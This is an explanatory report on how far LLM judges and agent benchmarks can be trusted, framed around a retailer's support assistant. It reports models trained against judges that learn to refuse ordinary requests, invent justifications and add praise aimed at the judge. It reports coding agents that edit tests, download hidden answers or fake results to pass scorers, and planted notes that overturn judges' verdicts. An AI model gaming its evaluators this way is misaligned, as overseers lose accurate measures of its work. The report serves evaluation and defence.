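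The second step takes the 80 questions that both models got wrong and checks whether they chose the same wrong option. Models in general choose some wrong options more often than others, so the audit estimates each option's popularity from the other models that got the question wrong. If three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of those models, two independent models would match 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The audit scores a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, subtracts the expected match rate, and multiplies by the negative logarithm of that rate so that unlikely matches count for more. A match on this question would add 0.42 to the total, compared with 1.95 on a question with nine equally popular wrong options. The program again simulates independent choices to test the result.

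### What the audit found

Kuai and colleagues ran both steps on their 18 models, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. Many of the strongest links were within the Llama and Qwen families, but the second step also linked GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the models then judged answers to 1,000 law and business questions. The researchers measured over-endorsement as the drop in a judge's precision for a particular target. Precision is the share of the answers a judge calls correct that are actually correct.

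Over-endorsement had a correlation of 0.508 with the index of joint failures and 0.520 with the index of matching wrong answers. The ordinary correlation between two models' failures barely predicted over-endorsement (0.063). The same indices also predicted over-endorsement on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, with correlations of 0.441 and 0.457.

The first index's correlation on MATH-500 depended heavily on the choice of weights. It was 0.032 without extra weight for easy questions. With squared weights it was 0.275, which was not statistically significant. Precision also depends on how many wrong answers the target gives, so part of the correlation may reflect how accurate the targets were.

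In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models' answers to exam questions without giving the judges an answer key. They measured similarity by how often a judge and a model gave the same response beyond what their accuracies would predict. Even after they adjusted for each model's accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

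They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, along with higher error correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture. Upgrading to a stronger judge may therefore make the evaluator more accurate but less independent.

These indices are better at finding suspicious pairs than at correcting scores. Kuai and colleagues combined three judges' votes, giving less weight to judges that depended on the target or on each other. Accuracy rose from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so the dependence measures added only about 0.1 points.

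### What a panel is good for

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for panels. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different families: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost about a seventh as much and agreed better with people. Its kappa on three sets of factual questions was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, each higher than its members' average. Compared with its best member, the panel scored higher on the first two sets and lower on the third, by less than 0.02 each time.

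Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of the main items on average. Voting raised accuracy 4.5 points above that average and 0.2 points above the best judge. A panel can beat its average judge and still lose to its best, because weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. This can happen even when errors are independent. For example, three such judges that are right 95%, 80% and 80% of the time reach only 94.4% by majority vote.

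A panel is therefore most useful to a company that doesn't know which judge is best. A company with enough labels to find out may do better using only the best judge, but it should confirm the choice on new answers, since a judge may have won a small comparison by chance.

A panel can be small. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared groups of judges with the average single judge on sentiment and toxicity. Two judges were enough to reduce the bias, and using more than three helped little further. Repeating one judge is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

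A panel's accuracy depends more on which judges it includes than on how many. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with less accurate judges whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points on all four datasets. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

Panels do better when the members solve the problem themselves instead of grading someone else's solution. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from a maths competition, while models from other families solved the same problems without seeing the candidates. The answer most models agreed on was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% when the first model scored its own candidates.

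Wrong answers to maths problems tend to scatter, so models rarely share one. The models all gave the same wrong answer on none of the competition problems, 3.0% of the graduate science questions and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options each. The retailer could use this method for refund amounts by having several models work out the correct sum from the policy and the order record. It wouldn't help with tone, which has no single correct answer.

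### When a second judge helps

A second model can review the first judge's work instead of voting. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 72B as the first model and five reviewers from other families. The questions contained a misleading cue: a claim that most people chose a wrong option, an expert endorsement of it, an irrelevant remark about it, or the user's opinion in favour of it. The reviewer read the first model's reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer. The table shows the share of correct final answers, with each figure based on 200 questions.

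| Reviewer | Majority opinion | Expert endorsement | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

In 13 of the 20 combinations, accuracy was lower with a reviewer than without one, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. On the majority-opinion questions, Kimi-K2.5 alone answered 87.5% correctly and Qwen alone answered 83.0%, but when Kimi-K2.5 reviewed Qwen's answers, accuracy fell to 40.0%. Roughly half of Qwen's correct answers must have turned into wrong ones after the review. A model that resists a bias itself may still be bad at correcting it in another model.

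Wang and colleagues raised average accuracy from 80.5% to 88.4% by choosing the reviewer that had worked best on each type of cue in a separate calibration set. This required knowing the type of cue in advance, but customers' messages aren't labeled by cue type. Replacing the first judge is sometimes simpler than adding a reviewer. When the task was to pick the better of two responses despite the user's stated preference, adding GPT-4o as a reviewer raised accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, but GPT-4o alone reached 58.5%.

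The retailer should therefore add a second judge only if labelled answers show that it is right where the current judge is wrong. If the current judge passes 12 bad answers, the retailer should count how many of those 12 the candidate rejects and how many correct verdicts it would overturn. The candidate should also grade before it sees the current judge's reasoning, because Kimi's results show how much worse a judge can do after reading another judge's reasoning.

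Cost is another reason to use two judges. A cheap judge can grade everything and pass its uncertain cases to an expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this saves money but adds little accuracy. When Jev passed uncertain cases to a language model from a lower-priced tier, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels.

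### When only people or executable checks will do

Sending split votes to people is a sensible use of a panel, but it misses errors that all the judges share. In Kohli's main test, the panel gave 280 wrong verdicts. People reviewing the 681 split votes would have caught about 251 of these errors, and the other 29 came from unanimous votes. The retailer should also have staff grade a random sample of unanimous passes. Even if they find no errors in 100 passes, the true error rate among unanimous passes could still be almost 4%.

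When a program can settle a question, its result should take precedence over the verdicts of any number of judges. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested committees of judges that accept a database query only if every member approves, and checked their decisions by running the queries. The retailer can check refunds in the same way, by comparing the amount paid with the amount that the order and the policy require.

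People are still needed to judge qualities that no program can check, especially when the judge and the assistant get the same easy questions wrong. If both have the return limit wrong, other judges trained on similar text may too, but staff who know the rule can catch the mistake. The retailer should rerun the joint-failure test after adding the correct policy to the judge's prompt.

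## Answers shaped to win the judge's approval

The tests described so far measure a judge's errors at one moment. Those errors can grow later, because a supplier that sees the judge's verdicts can keep changing its assistant until the verdicts improve, even if its answers don't get better. An answer's wording and the text around it can also change a verdict directly.

### When the judge becomes part of the product

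Much of the evidence comes from search engines, where judging a passage's relevance is almost the same task as ranking it. As more developers build a judge into their systems, the judge's rankings increasingly favor systems that imitate it. In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, the computer scientist Laura Dietz describes this as a feedback loop that is hard to notice. More developers adopt the judge because researchers have confirmed that it agrees with people about older systems and the leaderboard still shows no obvious problem.

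In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated this loop with 75 entries to TREC 2024, a public evaluation of search systems. They reordered every system's results using the labels of UMBRELA, the model judge that had scored the entries. The results improved when scored by human labels, but UMBRELA's scores rose far more. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

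The two sets of labels also produced less similar rankings of the systems. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Systems compared | Tau before reordering | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five, tau after reordering was −0.40, meaning the rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. This is weak evidence of circularity, because the best systems had nearly equal human scores and people had judged only 27 queries. Agreement among the top 20 was also poor before the reordering. An overall tau can hide poor agreement among the top systems, because, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out, adding weak systems that any judge can recognise raises the correlation. The inflated scores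 are stronger evidence of circularity, although the simulation is a worst case because it used the same labels for reordering and scoring.

Finding a judge inside a product isn't enough to tell whether the product is good, as two entries from one team show. The team designed one entry to exploit the evaluation by pooling results from 15 searches and sorting them with GPT-4o's relevance grades. It placed 5th by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by human labels. The other used a model judge to reorder the organisers' baseline results, which moved them from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th by human labels.

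*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a developer gains from knowing the hidden details of an evaluation. The researchers' system wrote reports with citations, and a model judge checked whether the citations supported the text and whether the report contained facts from a human-written list. Filtering the system's sentences with the judge's own prompt raised the citation score by 18% to 20%. When the system also had the list of facts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers compared one of these reports with an ordinary one and could not agree which contained more relevant facts.

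Dietz argues that the usual safeguards fail because developers can build any part of the evaluator into their systems, including a panel of judges or several versions of a prompt, and that human judgement is the only exception. This is slightly too strong, since developers can't copy a judge they don't know about, and they can train on human labels once someone publishes them. Her practical advice avoids the second problem by requiring new human labels for the current systems in every cycle. There is still little empirical evidence, as *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes.

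### How a score can rise while quality stays flat

Suppose the supplier trains the retailer's assistant through 12 versions, using the retailer's judge to reward good answers. Staff find that 60% of answers are good in every version they check. A judge from an unrelated developer, which the supplier never uses, grades the same answers.

| Version | Good answers, according to staff | Good answers the development judge passes | Bad answers the development judge passes | Development judge's score | Held-out judge's score |
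|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 60% | 95% | 35% | 71% | 63% |
| 8 | 60% | 95% | 60% | 81% | 64% |
| 12 | 60% | 95% | 80% | 89% | 66% |

The development judge's score rises by 27 points, of which three come from good answers that it used to fail and 24 from bad answers that it now passes. Version 12 clears the retailer's 88% threshold with a score of 89%, although it would serve customers no better. Correcting that score using version 1's error rates would not solve the problem, because the estimated true rate would be 99%.

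Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed a similar divergence in real training. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on medical questions using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

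Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the apparent progress was false. At regular checkpoints, they had three leading models from different developers recheck the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. These figures are probably too low, because a credit counted as false only if all three models rejected it. GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely covered the right topic.

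A stronger judge didn't correct the rubric's flaws, however. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. After the model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three outside judges preferred it to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The retailer's rubric has the same weakness if it rewards empathy and explanation but doesn't penalise false or irrelevant statements.

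Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the average score Claude gave the 8B model late in training by up to 7 points. But the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

Models exploit some of a judge's weaknesses sooner than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in judges. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, models began exploiting six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. The review also describes an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs without access to the judge.

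A warning sign that is easier to check is a judge that gives nearly every answer full marks. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples from a training run. Such a judge can no longer distinguish a good answer from a slightly worse one, so a high average score is weak evidence of quality.

### Style, non-answers and text aimed at the judge

Changing only the style of an answer can change a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* tested widely used safety judges and found that changes like this raised the share of harmful answers the judges missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Deliberate attacks made some judges pass every harmful answer. Both figures are worst cases, so they are a reason to test a judge but not an estimate of its error rate.

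A model can also learn to earn high scores without answering the request. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against judges that reason before they score. One model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a justification and add text aimed at the judge, including praise for its own answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the study's gold-standard judge, gave these non-answers high marks.

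The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge, different questions and pairwise comparison. GPT-4.1 rated the model's creative writing above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 89.2%. Two Qwen models trained in the same way did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

Neither changing the judge's prompt nor adjusting scores for style solved the problem. The prompt already contained rules against such text, and GPT-OSS-120B still missed the pattern after the researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target it. Arena-Hard can adjust scores for style, such as length and formatting. Without this adjustment, a second Llama model, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, won more than 95% of comparisons. With it, the model still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2%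 on hard prompts.

Reading the outputs did expose the strategy, which appeared consistently in more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. The retailer should therefore have staff read a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers from each new version. A program can also flag every refusal where the order record shows the customer was entitled to a refund.

### What the judge reads around the answer

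Judges also respond to information that has no bearing on quality. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and found that judges favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges grade differently when they are told the consequences of their verdicts. Three open-weight judges graded the same 1,520 responses under four prompts. One prompt was neutral. In the others, the judges were told that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to its use by millions of people. The judges were more lenient on average under all three than under the neutral prompt, even though the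 researchers had expected the prospect of wider use to make them stricter.

The size of the effect is less certain than the paper suggests. Its summary gives average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks, but averaging its detailed results for those benchmarks gives 0.3 to 2.6. Of the 72 combinations of judge, prompt, benchmark and type of response, 46 shifted towards leniency, 16 shifted towards strictness and 10 didn't change. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful answers that a DeepSeek-R1 model flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when high scores meant wider use. On the other safety benchmark, the same judge with the same prompt flagged slightly more answers.

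Gupta and colleagues also searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning records for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to find occasionally in discussions of harmful content. An auditor who gets such a result should first check that the search works by running it on a record that contains the words. Whether or not the search worked, the retailer has no reason to give its judge information about the launch decision, and loses nothing by leaving it out.

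Messages from other agents can change both an agent's answer and a judge's rating of it. When six simulated peers all gave the same wrong answer to questions about common misconceptions, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that the agent's revised answer supported the wrong one rose from 14.2% to 32.6%. With the answers held fixed in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, a Mistral judge's ratings rose when the peers were right and fell when they were wrong, while ratings from Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini judges moved the other way. No single correction can fix both reactions, so the retailer should grade each answer with and without the messages and report the results for each judge separately.

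Tools that let a judge verify facts don't remove the problem. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges the agent's full transcript and access to the files or database it had worked on. They then added a false note that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. When the Claude judges changed a correct verdict, they had usually found the right evidence, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A note in the middle of the transcript had about half the effect of one in the judge's instructions, but the transcript is the part that an agent under test can write to.

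A one-line warning not to trust earlier verdicts cut the share of the judge's correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. If every note contradicts the judge, the warning improves overall accuracy when the judge alone is right more than about 58% of the time. For example, a judge that is right on 80 of 100 cases alone falls to about 72 with the note, and to about 78 with the warning added. The researchers knew what kind of note to warn against, so the warning may work less well when that isn't known in advance.

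### A test battery

These five tests cover both optimisation against the judge and the effects of wording.

| Test | How the retailer runs it | Result to expect from a sound judge |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that keep the meaning | Make 100 answers longer or change their formatting; staff confirm that the grade should not change | Few verdicts change, and about as many rise as fall |
| Edits that break correctness | Put a wrong refund amount or deadline into good answers, but keep the polished wording | The judge fails almost all of them |
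| Planted bad answers | Mix 60 needless refusals, empty apologies and answers with text aimed at the judge into ordinary conversations | The judge passes none |
| Held-out judge | Have a judge from an unrelated developer grade every version, and keep it out of training, selection and rubric writing | Its score moves in the same direction as the development judge's |
| Periodic human rating | Staff grade fresh answers from each major version without seeing the version or the judge's verdict | The judge's error rates stay about the same |

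RAND's Judge Reliability Harness can produce many of the edits. In the first test, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose longer wording turns 12 fails into passes and 3 passes into fails. The pass rate rises by 9 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. If 8 fails had become passes and 7 passes had become fails, the judge would be unreliable but would not reward length.

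Even if the judge passes none of the 60 planted answers, its false-pass rate on that kind of answer could still be about 5%. The third test also covers only tricks the retailer thought of, and training can produce others.

Human rating is the only one of the five tests that doesn't depend on the retailer guessing the trick or on a second model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives a useful example, in which three of the researchers rated 150 responses without seeing which model had written them, the stage of training, or the judge's score. The judge's agreement with them was 0.786, close to their 0.807 with one another. The retailer should calculate these figures separately for each version, because good agreement on early versions can hide a decline on later ones. With 200 answers from each of two versions, the margin of error on the difference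 between their pass rates is about ±10 points, so the ratings could contradict a 27-point rise but not a 5-point one.

### Reading the gap between two judges

Yang and colleagues treat a divergence between the development judge and the held-out judge as a sign of gaming, because a fixed bias would shift a judge's scores by a constant and could not make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument needs refining for pass rates, because a judge with fixed error rates also shrinks real changes, multiplying them by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If J is 0.9 for the development judge and 0.5 for the held-out judge, a real improvement of 20 points raises their scores by 18 and 10 points, so the gap widens by 8 points even without gaming.

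A widening gap between the two judges' scores is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger if one score rises while the other stays flat or falls. If both judges do better than chance and their error rates stay fixed, their scores on the same questions must move in the same direction. If they don't, and chance doesn't explain the difference, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. Staff can't tell from the scores which judge is at fault, because the held-out judge might be marking down a real improvement. They can find out by grading a sample of the answers on which the two judges disagree.

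A held-out judge is less likely to reveal the problem if it comes from the same family as the development judge. Suppose the supplier picks the highest-scoring of 12 equally good versions, without training on the verdicts. If the development judge's leniency varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's score will be about 4.9 points too high on average, because the largest of 12 normally distributed values lies on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If the held-out judge's leniency varies by the same amount, its score for the winner will be too high by an average of 4.9 points times the correlation between the two judges' leniency. That is only 1.0 point if the correlation is 0.2, but 3.9 points if it is 0.8, which makes the supplier's choice look sound.

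In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning judges were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and models trained against those judges also fooled GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers trained judges without that reasoning, the models still learned to satisfy their training judge, but their gains did not carry over to GPT-OSS-120B. The Llama model also fooled GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as GPT-OSS-120B, so this doesn't show that an unrelated judge would have failed too.

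Auditors should check whether "held-out" refers to the questions, the judge or both. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B judged some models during training and GPT-OSS-120B graded them afterwards, so the final grader was stronger but from the same family. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the questions were held out but the judge was the same. New questions can reveal that a model has memorised its training prompts, but not that it has learned what earns a high score from that judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* acknowledges that it has not yet checked its results against people or other judges.

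Even an unrelated judge is no longer a held-out test once the supplier sees its scores and uses them to choose between versions. The retailer can delay this by keeping the judge's name and individual verdicts private, using the judge only for major versions, and replacing it after the supplier has learned its results.

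## Scorers that run where the agent works

An agent that can access its scorer may be able to tamper with it, even if the scorer runs tests and so isn't affected by a confident tone. The retailer's support assistant has little opportunity to do this because its scorer runs on a separate machine, but coding agents often have more. Suppose the retailer also wants an agent to maintain the program that calculates refunds, and tests several agents on 200 old bugs in that program.

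### Why the verdict rests on things the agent can reach

Reading repaired code rarely shows whether it works, so the scorer runs it on orders whose correct refunds are known. Many benchmarks do this in the same container where the agent worked, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The agent's code then runs beside the tests and can often reach the same files. Even after the agent has stopped, its code may be able to change the tests, the software that runs them, the stored answers or the log from which the scorer reads the result.

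Restoring the test files before grading closes only one of these routes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a coding benchmark whose original scorer restored the test files but not the programs that ran them, so an agent could get full marks without repairing anything. Sharing an environment with the scorer can also hurt honest agents. In 44 runs, the hidden tests failed to install because the agent had edited files that they needed to replace.

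### Eight flaws and an automated audit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of agents gaming benchmarks and sorts the causes into eight classes, each a failure to keep two things separate.

| Flaw | What the evaluator failed to keep apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent's workspace and the scorer's | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's repair and the tests in one container |
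| Answers shipped with the test | The agent and the answers | NetArena's public code repository includes 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Agent's output run as code | Answers and commands | One AgentBench scorer could execute text from the agent's answer |
| Text aimed at a judge | The answer and the judge's instructions | WebArena doesn't mark where the agent's answer begins and ends in the judge's prompt |
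| Weak string matching | A correct answer and one that merely contains the right word | Some WebArena tasks accept any answer that includes the expected number |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A scoring error and an acceptable result | MLE-bench doesn't treat a crash in its scorer as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | Evidence and the agent's own claims | FrontierSWE reads the score from a folder where the agent can write |
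| Excessive permissions | What the task needs and the rest of the machine | An AgentBench container can control other containers on the same computer |

The researchers built these classes into BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages:

1. It maps the trust boundaries, which are the places where something the agent controls reaches the evaluator.
2. It scans those places for the eight flaws and records where each one is and how serious it looks.
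3. It demonstrates the problem by building an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

The demonstration matters because a flaw that looks serious in the code may be harmless in practice, whereas anyone can check whether an exploit raises the score.

Results reported in May 2026 cover ten benchmarks with between 17 and 5,030 tasks each. BenchJack listed 219 flaws, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The number of flaws is a poor measure of a benchmark's security because most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single isolation failure can do more damage than dozens of errors in individual tasks.

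Wang and colleagues also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that returns nothing. Any task where it scores above zero has a fault in its scoring logic. Other questions cover whether the agent's container includes the answers, whether the agent has more network access than it needs, and whether the scorer silently leaves crashed tasks out of the average.

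A clean result from BenchJack does not prove that a benchmark is secure. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested BenchJack, with the demonstration stage switched off, on human-confirmed exploits in three sets of tasks. Across five runs, BenchJack found every link in 94% of the exploits on ClawsBench, but only 25% on SkillsBench and 23% on Terminal-Bench 3. The researchers' own tool, also called BenchShield, found between 77% and 100%. They had an interest in their tool doing better, but a scanner that works from a fixed list of patterns is likely to miss flaws unlike those on its list.

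### What patching achieved

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), up to three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no more exploits there.

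SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit after patching. A patch can block one way of abusing a shared environment, but the scorer still runs in the same environment as the agent's code, so such benchmarks need a redesign.

Giving the scorer its own container is the obvious redesign, though estimates of how much this helps vary widely. Zheng and colleagues traced the confirmed exploits in 178 BenchShield task packages. A scorer in its own container would have removed 82% to 95% of the exposure in each of four categories, including reading hidden answers and tampering with trusted files. It would have removed none of the exposure from counting errors as passes or defining success too loosely.

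In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let attackers look for new ways to exploit the scorer and got a bleaker result. They also had a weaker model repeatedly attack and repair the scorer, keeping a repair only if legitimate solutions still passed. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 then did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Version of the benchmark | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, scoring code hidden | Successful attacks, scoring code visible |
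|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Scorer in its own container | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Same, after repeated repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the scorer from the agent did little by itself to stop attackers who could read the scoring code, because the scorer still received the agent's files. In one task, the software copied the whole project folder into the new container, including tests that the agent had replaced. Repeating the repairs also mattered. When the researchers collected up to 15 attacks and made a single repair, with the same checks on honest solutions, attackers who could read the code still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts.

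### An exploitable benchmark and an exploited score

All these attackers were trying to cheat. Their success shows that a benchmark is exploitable, meaning that an agent could pass without doing the task. A published score is exploited only if some of its passes were obtained that way, and an auditor needs records of the runs to establish this. Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that got full marks on the same data-matching task, one by working from the supplied data and the other by downloading the hidden answers.

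Rates of cheating can vary widely on a single benchmark. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the share fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The agents' software and network access differed between these groups of runs, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by honesty. With rates this varied, no standard discount can correct every score on an exploitable benchmark.

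Earlier audits found much less cheating. Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched CAISI's past evaluations for it. Agents had cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the specified weakness.

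An agent that used a forbidden source might have been able to pass without it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-bench Pro used a fix the model had found online or in the project's history. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model, Composer. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Not counting any pass that used a known fix would have lowered the score to about 32%, so Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks itself. Rerunning the benchmark with these restrictions therefore gives a better estimate of the agent's ability than not counting suspicious passes, although the restrictions may also block some legitimate work.

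Exploitation can also change how models compare. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 at first scored 79.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0%. In the restricted environment, Composer was 3.6 points behind GPT-5.4.

The company submitting an agent may also be responsible. The Terminal-Bench team removed one entry whose software contained encrypted solutions and another whose agent had received the test files, which the submitter said was an accident. The team now requires a transcript for every passing attempt on its 2.0 leaderboard.

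### How SplitBench separates the test from the verdict

Zeng and colleagues' separate container has a remaining weakness: the agent's code runs in the same place that produces the verdict. SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues presented in November 2026, separates running the tests from judging the results. Suppose one bug makes the retailer's program ignore a $6 return fee, so that the correct refund for a $60 kettle is $54. SplitBench would test a repair like this:

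1. The agent works in its own environment with the task's public files. It can reach only the websites the task allows, and the hidden tests are elsewhere.
2. The agent's environment shuts down. SplitBench copies out the files that the agent changed in the folders meant for its work. Running processes and any tools the agent altered elsewhere stay behind.
3. SplitBench puts the copied files into a fresh test environment, which has no network access. It treats everything there as untrusted.
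4. A separate program, the Oracle, sends in the order details but not the expected answer of $54.
5. A small program in the test environment runs the repaired calculator on the order and returns the result.
6. SplitBench checks the format and size of the reply. The Oracle then compares the value with $54 and issues the verdict.

Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets a new test environment, so nothing left over from one can affect the next.

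A forged report that all the tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle compares values. Even if the agent's code takes over the whole test environment, it must still return $54 for an order the agent has never seen. With enough varied orders, returning the right values should be about as hard as repairing the program.

### What the attacks found

Coding agents did the conversions mentioned earlier, covering 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE at a median cost of about $10 per task. The converted tasks' scores agreed with those of the benchmarks' original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons and disagreed in 18. In five of the disagreements, an original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had edited the tests or added its own.

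During the conversions, the agents also wrote 429 attacks on the scoring. The native graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 is more informative than the zero, because the researchers admitted a converted task to the study only if it rejected its attacks.

A later set of 360 attempts is a fairer test of SplitBench. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked every converted task twice, once with only a description of the design and once with the scoring code as well. It never had the file of expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 53 attempts, and the table covers the other 307.

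| Outcome | Description only | Scoring code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the requested work | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
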